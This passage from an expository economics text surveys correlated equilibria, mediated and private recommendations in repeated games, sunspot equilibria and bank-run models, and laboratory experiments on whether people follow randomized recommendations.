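Impatient players care about the order because the one who contributes first waits for the benefit. The coin makes their expected payoffs equal, and Prokopovych and Smith show that 0.8 each is the highest equal payoff any public lottery can provide.

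They prove that private recommendations can do better when δ is close enough to 0.5. The 0.89 in the table comes from a hand calculation with their method. The mediator recommends contributing to both players with probability 0.6, to only player 1 with probability 0.2, and to only player 2 with probability 0.2. If both contribute, the procedure repeats in the next round. If only one does, that player averages 1.6 a round from then on and the other player averages zero, mostly because the other player has to contribute alone. If neither contributes, cooperation ends.

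A player told to contribute expects the other to contribute with probability 0.75. Keeping the money therefore gains 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.85, on average. But it gives up future payoffs that average 1.07 a round and are worth about 0.87 today, so the player obeys by a narrow margin. A player told to keep the money gets 2 now and nothing later, which is better than the 1.73 from contributing.

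As in the road game, private recommendations help because neither player knows for certain that the other will contribute. As δ approaches 0.5, the mediator can recommend more and more often that both contribute, and each player's payoff approaches 1. Both players get more from the device than from the public coin, but a player who could count on going second in the fixed order would get less by switching to the device.

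### Revealing instructions after the round

In repeated games, private recommendations have the drawback that when a player keeps the money, the others cannot tell whether the mediator recommended it. The device in the last example avoids this problem because a player who keeps the money while the other contributes averages zero afterwards, even if the mediator recommended keeping it. Other plans need to treat a player who followed a recommendation differently from one who ignored it.

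In a second example from Prokopovych and Smith, the discount factor is 0.5 and a lone contributor loses 1 instead of 0.4. Suppose the players toss a public coin before the first round. On heads, both contribute in every round and average 1 each. On tails, only player 1 contributes in the first round and both contribute afterwards, so player 1 averages 0 and player 2 averages 1.5. If either player deviates from this plan, cooperation ends.

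This is an equilibrium if both can see the coin. If a mediator replaces the coin with private recommendations that stay secret, player 2 can cheat.

1. The mediator tells both players to contribute.
2. Player 2 keeps the money and gets 2, while player 1 contributes.
3. Player 1 sees that only one of them contributed, which is also what would have happened on tails.
4. The plan for tails calls for both to contribute from then on, so player 2 averages 1.5 instead of 1.

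Ending cooperation whenever player 2 keeps the money would stop the cheating, but it would also punish player 2 for following the instruction to keep it on tails. Prokopovych and Smith prove that no device whose messages stay private can produce these average payoffs.

To solve this, the mediator publishes both recommendations at the end of each round. In step 3, player 1 then learns that player 2 was supposed to contribute, and cooperation ends. Player 2 now averages 1 from cheating, the same as from obeying, so player 2 no longer has a reason to cheat.

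Such a device keeps players uncertain while they choose and gives them a common record afterwards. Prokopovych's doctoral thesis, *Essays On Repeated Games* (2005), shows that it can produce every payoff available from private recommendations alone or from public lotteries. *Communication, correlation and cheap-talk in games with public information*, by Heller, Solan and Tomala, proves that talk can replace the mediator in a broad class of games, including repeated ones, when there are at least three players who always share the same information about the game.

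### A partnership in which nobody sees effort

Disclosure is even more useful when players cannot see each other's actions. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) studies two partners who each put effort into a joint project every round. If their efforts are a₁ and a₂, the project succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, capped at 1. Each partner gains 1 from a success and bears a cost of q times the square of their own effort. Both see whether the project succeeds, but neither sees the other's effort.

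At q = 2.8, the one-round game and the repeated game compare as follows.

| | Effort of each partner | Chance of success | Payoff of each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round Nash equilibrium | 0.18 | 36% | 0.27 |
| Best equal payoff in the repeated game | 0.50 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Highest equal payoff possible | 0.36 | 71% | 0.36 |

At the ideal level of effort, the project fails 29 percent of the time even if nobody shirks. Punishing every failure would be wasteful, but partners would shirk if failures were ignored. They do best by working so hard that the project can fail only if someone shirks, and by returning to the one-round equilibrium if it ever fails. This plan requires a discount factor of at least 0.982. Radner and colleagues prove that greater patience doesn't help, because no equilibrium with discounting gives the partners an average payoff above 0.30.

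*Correlation in Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Prokopovych, 2008) describes a way to overcome this limit. A device sends the partners private messages at the start of each round and publishes the recommended efforts at the end, which makes the partnership more efficient. The following example, worked out by hand rather than taken from that paper, shows how this can happen.

In 90 percent of rounds, the mediator tells both partners to choose an effort of 0.35. In the other 10 percent, the mediator tells one partner, picked at random, to choose 0.65 instead. These rounds serve as tests because the two recommended efforts add up to 1, so the project fails only if a partner disobeys.

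After each round, the mediator publishes the instructions. If the project failed in an ordinary round, the partners attribute the failure to bad luck and carry on. If it failed in a test round, someone must have shirked, and the partners return to the one-round equilibrium permanently.

A partner told to choose 0.35 does not know whether the round is a test, but there is about a 5 percent chance that it is, and shirking in a test risks ending the partnership's gains forever. A discount factor of about 0.996 is high enough to make both partners follow the instructions. Each then averages 0.345, which is 15 percent more than the limit without the device. More patient partners could use fewer tests and get closer to 0.36.

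The mediator must publish the instructions after the partners choose their efforts. If the partners saw them earlier, they would shirk in ordinary rounds. If they never saw them, they could not distinguish a failed test from the 27 percent of rounds that end in honest failure.

In this example, a failed test proves that someone shirked but not who. In *Mediated Partnerships*, Rahman and Obara (2010) consider the more general problem of rewarding partners whose efforts are hidden. They find that a mediator helps by having the group behave in different ways at different times, since each way can expose a different kind of cheating and show that some partner is innocent. Partners without a mediator can instead report their own random choices afterwards, but they then need a reason to report truthfully. Michihiro Kandori used this approach in 2003 to prove a folk theorem under weaker conditions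 than before.

Secrecy may be useful only for a time. *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard* (Vong, 2025) studies a firm that communicates with a worker and the worker's clients. Early on, the firm sometimes does best by randomising between letting the worker cut corners and requiring effort, and telling only the worker the result. Eventually the firm stops these secret draws and makes all communication public.

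### When each player sees something different

The partners at least agree on whether their project succeeded. Under private monitoring, each player sees only their own noisy evidence about what the others did, so the players may disagree about whether anyone cheated. Talking during the game can then become essential.

*Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) gives an example that could describe two neighbours who each decide every week whether to test a shared well. If both test it, each gets 2. If only one does, that neighbour loses 1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, both get nothing. The neighbours do not observe these payoffs during the game.

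The well is equally likely to be safe or unsafe each week. Suppose a neighbour who does the work gets the right answer 99 percent of the time, while one who shirks gets a random answer. Their answers then agree about 98 percent of the time if both work, but only half the time if either shirks.

Each neighbour's answer is "safe" half the time whatever the other does, so on its own it contains no information about shirking. If the neighbours can't talk, neither can respond to what the other did, and the only equilibrium is for both to shirk.

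Suppose instead that they announce their answers at the same time every week. Nobody can verify the announcements, but the neighbours keep working only as long as all past announcements have matched. Shirking now ends cooperation with probability one half, whatever the shirker announces. Lying about an honest result is also unattractive, because it raises the chance of a mismatch from about 2 percent to 98 percent. With a discount factor of 0.9, each neighbour averages about 1.7.

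Honest neighbours will still disagree eventually, and this simple plan then ends cooperation for good. Awaya and Krishna also construct a more forgiving plan for games with more possible signals. It converts the reports into a score, which sets the odds that a public lottery will trigger the punishment. Small disagreements therefore carry only a small risk of punishment, and everyone switches to the punishment at the same time because they all see the lottery's result.

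Communication helps in only some games of this kind. If the players' signals match closely only when both shirk, a shirker can report a random signal and produce the same pattern of reports as an honest worker. Awaya and Krishna show that cooperation is then impossible with or without communication.

Their examples use signals that are extremely uninformative on their own, but the result does not depend on that. In *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021), Awaya studies players whose individual signals contain a little information about cheating. In one case, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1. If the players can change their actions very frequently, they can get about 0.89 each when they can talk and 0 when they can't.

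These gains go to the players and may come at other people's expense. Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, apply the same idea to firms that secretly cut prices. Talking helps the firms monitor each other, which raises their profits and the prices their customers pay.

### How poor monitoring limits repeated play

Awaya and Krishna's 2019 paper also limits what players can achieve without talking. If the others cannot detect cheating, a player can switch to one fixed action for good without any response. An equilibrium must make this unprofitable, which is the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium of the one-round game. If the others can detect cheating slightly, the condition may fail by at most

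2ηδ²/(1 − δ) times the largest payoff in the game

where η is the most that one player's action can change the probability of any event in the others' signals.

In the three-player linear game, suppose δ is 0.9 and η is 0.001. The largest payoff is €13.33, so the formula gives about 22 cents. Since each euro contributed costs the contributor a third of a euro, average contributions cannot exceed about 65 cents out of every €10, even if the players have a public lottery. If they could see each other's contributions, they could give the full €10.

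The limit weakens as δ rises, and Takuo Sugaya proved in 2015 that very patient players can cooperate without talking under quite general conditions. In *Perfect communication equilibria in repeated games with imperfect monitoring*, Tristan Tomala also derives a folk theorem for private monitoring, but with a mediator. The equilibria in his theorem remain equilibria after every sequence of messages from the mediator.

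Private evidence can itself serve as a correlation device. Awaya and Krishna describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which matching moves pay both players 10, while different moves pay the winner 11 and the loser nothing. Independent mixing pays 7 each, and no correlated equilibrium of a single round pays more. But suppose players who match in one round both receive the same random signal, which names a move for the next. They can then match in every round and get 10 each, as long as δ is at least 3/11. A player who deviates gains 1 but loses the shared signal, and the two may need several rounds to match again.

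*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) shows that if a group is large and one person's behaviour barely affects what anyone observes, play in every round must be close to an equilibrium of the one-round game. That equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium if everyone sees the same evidence, and a correlated equilibrium if each player sees something different. In the linear public good game, contributions therefore fall towards zero if the discount factor and the multiplier stay fixed while the group grows and each person's influence on the evidence shrinks towards zero. In games like the shared workshop, where correlated equilibria of a single round pay much more than Nash equilibria, private signals could still raise payoffs substantially.

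## Markets that follow an irrelevant public signal

In repeated games, useful signals often contain evidence about what other players have done. Traders can also coordinate on a random event that carries no information about past behaviour or the value of their goods. Economists call such an event a sunspot, a joking reference to William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who tried to explain business cycles by activity on the sun.

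In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Cass and Shell (1983) require a sunspot to leave the economy's fundamentals unchanged, meaning what people own, want and can produce. In a sunspot equilibrium, the event still affects what people end up with because each person expects others to respond to it. This can leave everyone better off or everyone worse off.

### A signal that starts a bank run

*Do Sunspots Matter?* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014) uses a game in which ten depositors each have 1 unit in a bank. A depositor can withdraw early and receive 1.54, or wait. The bank doubles what remains after the early withdrawals and divides it equally among those who waited. If the bank cannot pay 1.54 to everyone who withdraws early, it splits its 10 units among them, and those who waited get nothing. The table shows one depositor's payoff.

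| Other depositors who withdraw | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from withdrawing | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Payoff from waiting | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.54 | 1.28 | 0.38 | 0 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria. If everyone waits, each gets 2. If everyone withdraws, each gets 1, and a depositor who waited alone would get nothing.

Now suppose a newspaper prints either "calm" or "run" at random each morning. If depositors wait on "calm" and withdraw on "run", nobody gains by ignoring the headline. On "run", a depositor expects the other nine to withdraw, so withdrawing pays 1 and waiting pays 0. On "calm", waiting pays 2 and withdrawing pays 1.54. The headline contains no information about the bank, but depositors can use it to predict correctly what the others will do.

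The newspaper acts as a public lottery over two Nash equilibria, so following it is a correlated equilibrium. If "run" appears with probability q, each depositor's expected payoff is 2 − q. Whether that is a gain depends on what depositors would do without the newspaper.

| Behaviour without the signal | Payoff of each depositor | Effect of the signal on each depositor |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits | 2 | A loss of q |
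| Each withdraws independently with probability 0.30 | 1.54 | A gain if q is below about 0.46 |
| Everyone withdraws | 1 | A gain of 1 − q |

The middle row, calculated by hand, is the symmetric mixed equilibrium. It is unstable because if depositors become slightly more likely to withdraw, withdrawing becomes the better choice for all of them.

No signal can improve on the equilibrium in which everyone waits, since 2 is the highest payoff in the game. A single depositor who recognises that the headline is meaningless still cannot escape a run. At least six depositors would have to wait together to do better than they do in the run. Six would get 1.28 each, while five would get only 0.92 each.

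### Why people deposit in a bank that might fail

A random signal can also explain why bank runs happen at all. In the standard theory, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983, people would never deposit their money if they knew a run was coming. Shell (2007) explains in *Sunspot Equilibrium*, a survey of the field, that this rules out a run that is certain to happen, but not one that depends on a random signal, or "sunspot". If the chance of a run is small enough, people deposit and accept the risk.

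Suppose savers in the game above could earn 1.2 elsewhere. They would avoid a bank that was certain to suffer a run, because they would get only 1. They would use a bank whose depositors followed the newspaper as long as q was below 80 percent, since 2 − q would then be more than 1.2.

A bank could prevent runs by offering a different contract, but this may reduce the benefits of banking. Shell reports that the best contract tolerates runs when they are unlikely, even though a run lowers every depositor's payoff, and prevents them when they are likely.

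### A price that changes when only some traders see the signal

The newspaper moves depositors between two outcomes that were already Nash equilibria. A signal that only some traders see can also produce outcomes that were not. Aumann, Peck and Shell (1988), in *Asymmetric Information and Sunspot Equilibria*, describe a market with two types of trader. One type owns 10 units each of a good called grain here, and the other owns 10 units each of a good called cloth. Only the grain owners see the signal, a sunspot. With very many traders, the equilibrium is as follows.

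| Signal | Probability | Grain sold by each grain owner | Cloth sold by each cloth owner | Price of a unit of grain, in cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/5 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| β | 4/5 | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |

The price of grain is four times as high after α as after β, although the amounts of grain and cloth in the economy never change. After α, each grain owner expects the others to sell little and the price to be high. At the high price, 2 units of grain buy as much cloth as 8 units would at the low price, and the owner prefers to keep the rest. Each grain owner therefore does best to sell the amount in the table.

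The cloth owners would offer less cloth if they knew grain was expensive and more if they knew it was cheap. Since they do not see the signal, they offer 5 as a compromise. If they could see the signal, the arrangement would break down, much as private recommendations fail in the road game if both players can see them.

Aumann and colleagues choose the traders' preferences so that the market has only one equilibrium in which traders ignore sunspots, and that equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The equilibrium with sunspots therefore cannot be a lottery over equilibria in which traders ignore them.

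The sunspot equilibrium is also inefficient. On average, a grain owner consumes 3.2 units of grain and 5 of cloth, and a cloth owner consumes 6.8 of grain and 5 of cloth. All traders are risk-averse, so they would prefer to receive these average amounts for certain, and the economy has enough of both goods to provide them. At least one type of trader must therefore be worse off than in the efficient equilibrium without sunspots, though the other type may gain.

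*Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots* (Maskin and Tirole, 1987) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where two groups each produce a good for the other. The producers choose how much to work after seeing their signals but before learning the price. If everyone sees the same signal, it can only select among the equilibria that exist without it. New outcomes require signals that are related but not identical, and at least one group must work less when the price of its product rises over some range. The grain owners similarly sell less grain at the higher price.

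Maskin and Tirole also show that some economies in which everyone sees the current sunspot are mathematically equivalent to correlated equilibria with private signals. Young workers in these economies sell their output for a paper asset, which they later use to buy goods from the next generation. They know today's sunspot but not tomorrow's, which will affect how much the next generation produces and therefore what the asset will buy. Today's and tomorrow's sunspots serve the same purpose as two different private signals.

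### Where the two ideas differ

A correlation device only sends messages, but in some market models traders can also buy and sell contracts that pay out when a particular sunspot occurs. These contracts move wealth between traders, which changes the economy they face after the signal. An outcome that depends on such transfers may be a sunspot equilibrium without being a correlated equilibrium.

In Cass and Shell's model, an older generation can trade contracts that pay out depending on whether a sunspot appears, but a younger generation is born too late to do so. If the older traders expect prices to depend on the sunspot, they may arrange to be richer in one case than in the other. Their spending then depends on the sunspot too, which can make prices vary as they expected. Cass and Shell give an example with one equilibrium in which sunspots have no effect and at least one in which they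 do, even though everyone sees the same event.

If everyone could trade the contracts and agreed on the odds, sunspots would have no effect. Competitive markets would then produce an efficient outcome. When traders are risk-averse and total resources are fixed, a randomly varying outcome is never efficient because, as in the grain market, everyone would prefer their average consumption for certain. If traders disagree about the odds, they bet against each other, and sunspots then affect their consumption.

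Peck and Shell (1991), in *Market Uncertainty*, connect correlated and sunspot equilibria in market games, where each trader is large enough to influence prices. According to Shell's summary, every correlated equilibrium outcome is also a sunspot equilibrium outcome, but the reverse does not hold because of the transfers. Peck and Shell also prove that random outcomes are possible in these games unless the traders' initial holdings are already Pareto efficient, which leaves no reason to trade.

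### A coin toss that set laboratory prices

*Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) provided the first direct evidence that people can follow sunspots in a market. Duffy's later survey of experiments, *Macroeconomics*, describes the experiment's market, in which five buyers and five sellers could each trade two units. Each buyer had a high and a low set of values, and each seller had a high and a low set of costs. The high sets determined everyone's profits if the market price was at least 150, and the low sets did otherwise.

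These rules create two equilibria. If traders expect a high price, buyers are willing to bid more and sellers demand more, which makes the price high. If they expect a low price, buyers bid less and sellers accept less, which makes it low. The amount traded is the same in both equilibria.

Duffy and Fisher compared two ways of trading. Before each of ten trading periods, they tossed a coin in public and announced either "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low". The traders knew the coin determined the forecast.

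| Institution | How people traded | Did prices follow the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submitted sealed offers at the same time, and all trades took place at one price | Always |
| Double auction | Traders could see each other's offers and accept them at any time during the period | Only occasionally |

In the call market, traders had to commit to an offer without seeing what the others were doing, so the forecast was their only shared guide for the period. In the double auction, they could see the price forming and try to push it towards the level they preferred.

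Some traders had a reason to follow the coin. Two buyers and two sellers earned more in the high-price equilibrium, two of each earned more in the low-price equilibrium, and the remaining two traders earned the same in both. The coin therefore could not make everyone better off than a price that was always high or always low. It let each group have its preferred price some of the time, as a public coin does for the neighbours in the road game.

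When the announcements were "sunshine" and "rain" instead of "high" and "low", prices in the call market no longer followed them. In theory, arbitrary words could coordinate the traders equally well, but only if all the traders understood which price each word meant.

Practice can help give a signal meaning, although the evidence is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Ramon Marimon, Stephen Spear and Shyam Sunder, the signal was a blinking square on a screen, which at first changed in step with a real feature of the economy. Arifovic and Jiang report that participants kept reacting to the square after the real changes stopped, but according to Duffy's survey, the training did not lead them to coordinate on it.

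People may also follow signals that are of no use to them. Duffy describes an experiment by Dietmar Fehr, Frank Heinemann and Aniol Llorente-Saguer in which two players each chose a number from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer their numbers were. Without a signal, pairs quickly settled on 50. When both saw the same random signal of 0 or 100, they chose that number, which paid no more than matching at 50. When each saw a separate but highly accurate reading of the signal, they still followed their readings, although this was not an equilibrium and put their choices at opposite ends of the range whenever the readings differed.

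### Forecasts of a bank run

Arifovic and Jiang tested sunspots in the bank-run game with groups of ten playing 50 rounds. Before each round, everyone saw a forecast of either high or low withdrawals. In the version with the payoffs above, the high forecast was that "3 or more people will choose to withdraw". The instructions said that a random process generated the forecasts and that the experimenter knew no more than the participants did.

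In six practice rounds, the experimenters set the number of withdrawals in advance so that every forecast came true. The main test was whether participants would continue to follow the forecasts in the real game.

Arifovic and Jiang varied the payment for withdrawing early and ran six sessions with each payment. A higher payment uses up more of the bank's money, so waiting is worthwhile only if more depositors wait. The table shows the averages for each payment.

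| | Payment of 1.11 | Payment of 1.54 | Payment of 1.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who must wait to make waiting worthwhile | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Withdrawals out of 10 after a low forecast | 0.21 | 3.30 | 8.09 |
| Withdrawals out of 10 after a high forecast | 0.26 | 8.39 | 8.78 |
| Chance that the bank ran out of money after a low forecast | 0% | 19% | 92% |
| Chance that the bank ran out of money after a high forecast | 0% | 82% | 98% |

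The theory allows a sunspot equilibrium in all three versions, but the forecast had a large effect only in the middle one. When the early payment was low, waiting was more profitable and fairly safe, so almost everyone waited whatever the forecast. When it was high, waiting was so risky that most people withdrew even after a low forecast. At the middle payment of 1.54, participants had good reasons for either choice and little idea what the others would do, so many relied on the forecast.

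Even then, only four of the six groups followed the forecasts throughout. The other two followed them at first, but too many people kept withdrawing after low forecasts, so the forecasts proved wrong. From about the middle of the session, participants in these groups withdrew almost every time.

Whether the signal looks harmful or helpful depends on the comparison. In the group that followed it most closely, participants earned about 1.94 each after low forecasts and little more than 1 after high ones, according to a hand calculation from the reported withdrawals. They would have earned 2 in every round if they had all ignored the forecasts and waited. But the two groups that stopped following the forecasts ended up in a permanent run, which paid about 1 each.

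The experiment had no groups that played without forecasts, so it cannot show whether the signal raised or lowered payoffs on average. *Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures* (Arifovic, Jiang and Xu, 2011) studied the same game without signals. Groups avoided runs when few people had to wait and converged to runs when nearly everyone did. Between these extremes, outcomes varied widely across groups. A forecast could therefore prevent a run in one group and cause runs in another that would have avoided them.

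Groups of ten may also behave differently from the thousands of depositors at a real bank. Arifovic (2019) describes an extension of the experiment to groups of 70 to 90.

### What makes a signal harmful

When players want to do the same thing as each other and all prefer the same equilibrium, a signal that sometimes leads them to another equilibrium gives every player a lower average payoff than always playing the best one. In the road game and the futures market, by contrast, a public coin that selects between the two pure equilibria only changes who gets more.

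Everyone can prefer the same equilibrium in settings other than banking, too. Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, studied a laboratory economy in which each firm became more productive when other firms employed more people. High employment paid every firm more than low employment, yet participants often followed irrelevant announcements that moved them between the two. Some groups settled at high employment and others at low employment.

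The effect of a random signal also depends on whether the goods can be divided. In the grain market, everyone would prefer the average of the random outcomes, and the traders could provide it by dividing the goods. They could not do this with a single job or house. Shell reports that in economies with indivisible goods, sunspot equilibria can be efficient and often give everyone a higher expected payoff than any arrangement without chance. A lottery for a house, for example, gives each person a chance at something they could not share.

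Public statements outside the laboratory can also push people towards either equilibrium. Arifovic and Jiang mention a letter that US Senator Charles Schumer released in June 2008, questioning whether the bank IndyMac could survive. Some blamed the letter for causing panic among depositors. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Federal Reserve announced that its payment system was fully operational, and observers credited the announcement with helping to maintain confidence. Unlike the laboratory forecasts, both statements may have given people real information about the banks or the payment system, so their effects cannot be attributed to coordination alone.

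## Whether people follow recommendations in experiments

In the bank-run and market experiments, everyone saw the same announcement. Private recommendations are harder to follow because people must act without knowing what the others were told. Laboratory studies, mostly of games of chicken, have measured how often people follow such recommendations. People can follow them most of the time and still earn no more than they would without them, or earn more but less than the theory predicts.

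### Assigned contributions to a public good

Seely, Van Huyck and Battalio (2005), in *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games*, studied recommendations in a repeated public good game. A non-binding message, shown to the whole group, assigned each member a contribution. Assignments could improve efficiency, but only if participants followed them. In groups of four, it was difficult to get people to follow the assignment under which everyone would contribute the same amount and the group would do as well as possible.

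An assignment doesn't remove any temptation to free ride, so its success may depend on what the group will do in later rounds.

Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) point out in *Coordination via correlation* that these assignments involved no random device. The experiment therefore tested whether people would accept a public plan, not whether they would follow a lottery whose odds they knew.

### Private recommendations in chicken

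In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) used this version of chicken to try to produce a correlated equilibrium that pays more than any public lottery that treats the players alike.

| | Column player presses | Column player yields |
|---|---|---|
| Row player presses | 3, 3 | 48, 9 |
| Row player yields | 9, 48 | 39, 39 |

The device selected each of the two outcomes in which only one player presses with probability 0.375, and "both yield" with probability 0.25. If everyone followed the recommendations, each player would expect about 31.1. Using a fair public coin to choose between the first two outcomes would give each player 28.5. Independent mixing would give each 21 by a hand calculation, although Duffy and Feltovich report 20.4. They found that participants followed the recommendations roughly 80 percent of the time in the main version. Participants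 earned well above the mixed equilibrium payoff but less than 31.1.

People might have obeyed because the recommendations came from the experimenter, or because obeying led to high payoffs. To separate these possibilities, Duffy and Feltovich compared four devices, including one that lowers payoffs and one that is not an equilibrium. They used the game described earlier, in which each player gets 7 if both yield and nothing if both press. If only one presses, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3.

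The 192 participants played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without, and changed partners between rounds. Each participant saw recommendations from only one of the devices, knew its odds, and had been told that obeying was optional.

| Device | Chance of "both press", "one presses" and "both yield" | Payoff if all obey | Actual payoff | Recommendations obeyed | Obedience expected if players ignored the device |
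|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 6.33 | 5.44 | 73% | 53% |
| Coin between pure equilibria | 0, 1, 0 | 6.00 | 5.65 | 67% | 50% |
| Bad | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 4.80 | 5.18 | 54% | 48% |
| Not an equilibrium | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 6.80 | 5.35 | 60% | 58% |

The last column shows how often players would match their recommendations by chance if they played the mixed Nash equilibrium. Only the first two devices raised the rate of following recommendations clearly above that level.

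The device in the last row would pay the most if everyone obeyed, but a player told to yield could gain about 1.4 on average by pressing, because the other player would usually be yielding. In the last five rounds, participants obeyed the instruction to yield only 54 percent of the time, so they were not simply trying to please the experimenter. The bad device satisfied the obedience constraints, yet people became less willing to yield when it told them to. They were much less willing to follow it than the good device, although theory treats good and bad correlated equilibria alike.

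### Why frequent obedience did not raise earnings

Without recommendations, participants earned an average of 5.39, almost exactly the mixed Nash equilibrium payoff of 5.4. The good device raised average earnings by only 0.06 and the coin by 0.26. Duffy and Feltovich found no statistically significant differences in earnings between the four devices.

Obedience of 73 percent achieved little because one player's disobedience is enough to turn "one presses" into a clash. If two players each disobey about a quarter of the time, independently, both obey only slightly more than half the time. By hand calculation, the good device with the observed rates of obedience gives an expected payoff of about 5.38, no better than independent mixing. At 90 percent obedience it would be 5.95, still well short of the 6.33 from full obedience.

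The participants' choices support this. The good device was supposed to eliminate clashes, but both players pressed in 14 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent without recommendations. Both yielded less often than without the device.

In Cason and Sharma's game, players lose less from imperfect obedience relative to what they lose by playing independently. In the mixed equilibrium, they press 60 percent of the time and often earn only 3 each. If they follow recommendations 80 percent of the time, the same calculation gives about 28, a third more than independent mixing. A device can therefore raise earnings even if they fall short of its predicted payoff, but how much obedience this takes depends on the game.

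### Public messages and what they mean

A public coin requires less reasoning, because each player knows what the other has been told. In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) compared a coin with a device that draws one of three equally likely cards and shows each player only their own recommendation. If both players yield, each gets 14. If only one presses, that player gets 17 and the other gets 11. If both press, each gets 2. With these payoffs, either device gives each player an expected 14 if both follow it, compared with 13.25 in the equilibrium where they randomize independently.

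For each device, 48 people played 20 rounds with changing partners.

| Recommendation | Public coin: loss from disobeying | Public coin: obeyed | Private cards: loss from disobeying | Private cards: obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 3 | 69% | 3 | 65% |
| Yield | 9 | 88% | 3 | 75% |
| Both combined | | 78% | | 72% |

The losses assume that the other player obeys. The only significant difference between the two devices was in how often players obeyed "yield". With the coin, a player told to yield knows that pressing would cause a clash, whereas with the cards the other player might be yielding too. Bone and colleagues did not include a version without recommendations, so their experiment measures how often players obeyed but not how much they gained from having a device.

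People come much closer to the predicted payoff when they have no attractive alternative to following recommendations. Duffy, Lai and Lim used battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. If both choose X, player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 3. If both choose Y, the payoffs are reversed. If their choices differ, both get nothing. Players average 2.25 each in the mixed Nash equilibrium, where they randomize independently, and 6 each when a public coin flip decides whether both choose X or both choose Y.

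In Hong Kong, 214 students played 60 rounds, either with one fixed partner or with changing partners from a group of six. Before each round, some saw a random announcement of "X" or "Y", each equally likely. Others saw one of two symbols, "@" or "#", with no obvious connection to the choices. A third group saw no message.

| Announcement | Partners | Made the same choice | Average payoff | Average payoff in the last ten rounds |
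|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | Changing | 91% | 5.47 | 5.96 |
| Symbols | Changing | 58% | 3.48 | 4.04 |
| None | Changing | 55% | 3.29 | 3.58 |
| X or Y | Fixed | 86% | 5.14 | 5.27 |
| Symbols | Fixed | 92% | 5.49 | 6.00 |
| None | Fixed | 87% | 5.21 | 4.80 |

When participants changed partners, announcements of X or Y raised average earnings by two thirds, and by the end participants earned almost exactly the predicted amount. The symbols "@" and "#" barely helped, much as "sunshine" and "rain" did not guide prices in the laboratory market. Four of the nine groups never settled on what each symbol meant. Two others learned to play Y on "@" and X on "#", the reverse of the more common reading.

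Average earnings were higher with the coin, but not everyone would have preferred it. In one group without announcements, both players chose X in 84 percent of pairs. By a hand calculation, people in player 1's position earned about 7.6 a round, while their partners earned about 2.5. Any coin that treated the two sides equally would have given people in player 1's position less than 7.6.

When players kept the same partner, the announcements made no significant difference. Most pairs who received no announcements took turns, and two pairs did so perfectly throughout. Some pairs who saw symbols ignored them and also took turns, as groups did in the repeated volunteer's dilemma.

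### Why people disobey

One explanation for disobedience is that people doubt whether others will follow their recommendations. Cason and Sharma tested this by having some participants play against computers that always followed recommendations, and obedience rose. But these participants also no longer had to consider another person's earnings, so Cason and Sharma ran a control version that paid the computer's earnings to another human participant. People still followed the recommendations. Cason and Sharma concluded that people had disobeyed because they were uncertain what others would do, not because they cared about others' payoffs. Duffy and Feltovich interpreted the same results as showing that doubt, social preferences and mistakes all had some effect.

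Players who doubt that others will follow recommendations may disobey too, which makes the doubt correct. In Duffy and Feltovich's game, yielding is the better choice if the other player presses more than 40 percent of the time. With the bad device, at the observed rates of obedience, a player told to press faced a partner who pressed about 40 percent of the time, so obeying gained the player almost nothing. With the good device, a player told to press faced a partner who pressed 27 percent of the time, and a player told to yield faced one who pressed about half the time. Obeying was therefore the better choice in both cases, and participants who obeyed more often earned more. Those who disobeyed were too pessimistic about whether their partners would obey, or had other reasons.

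A second explanation is that players lose too little by disobeying. The best correlated equilibrium often lies where an obedience constraint holds with equality, which means a player can disobey that recommendation without losing anything. This happens in the road game and with Cason and Sharma's device. By a hand calculation from their payoffs, a player told to yield expects 21 from either yielding or pressing, so even a slight suspicion that the other player will disobey an instruction to press makes pressing better.

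Ties cannot fully explain disobedience, because people also disobey when it costs them money. With Duffy and Feltovich's good device, disobeying "press" costs 2 and disobeying "yield" costs 0.5, yet participants obeyed each instruction 73 percent of the time. In Bone and colleagues' experiment, obedience was highest where disobeying meant a loss of 9, but it ranged from 65 to 75 percent where the loss was 3. A designer can make a device safer by making obedience pay slightly more than disobedience, as the adjusted cards did in the road game, but a small margin may not change behaviour much.

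A third explanation is that people dislike unequal outcomes. In Bone and colleagues' game, a player told to press by the public coin can yield instead, which changes the payoffs from 17 and 11 to 14 each. People disobeyed "press" more often than "yield", as one would expect if some of them preferred the equal split. But yielding never pays less than 11, while pressing can pay as little as 2, so they may have yielded out of caution rather than fairness.

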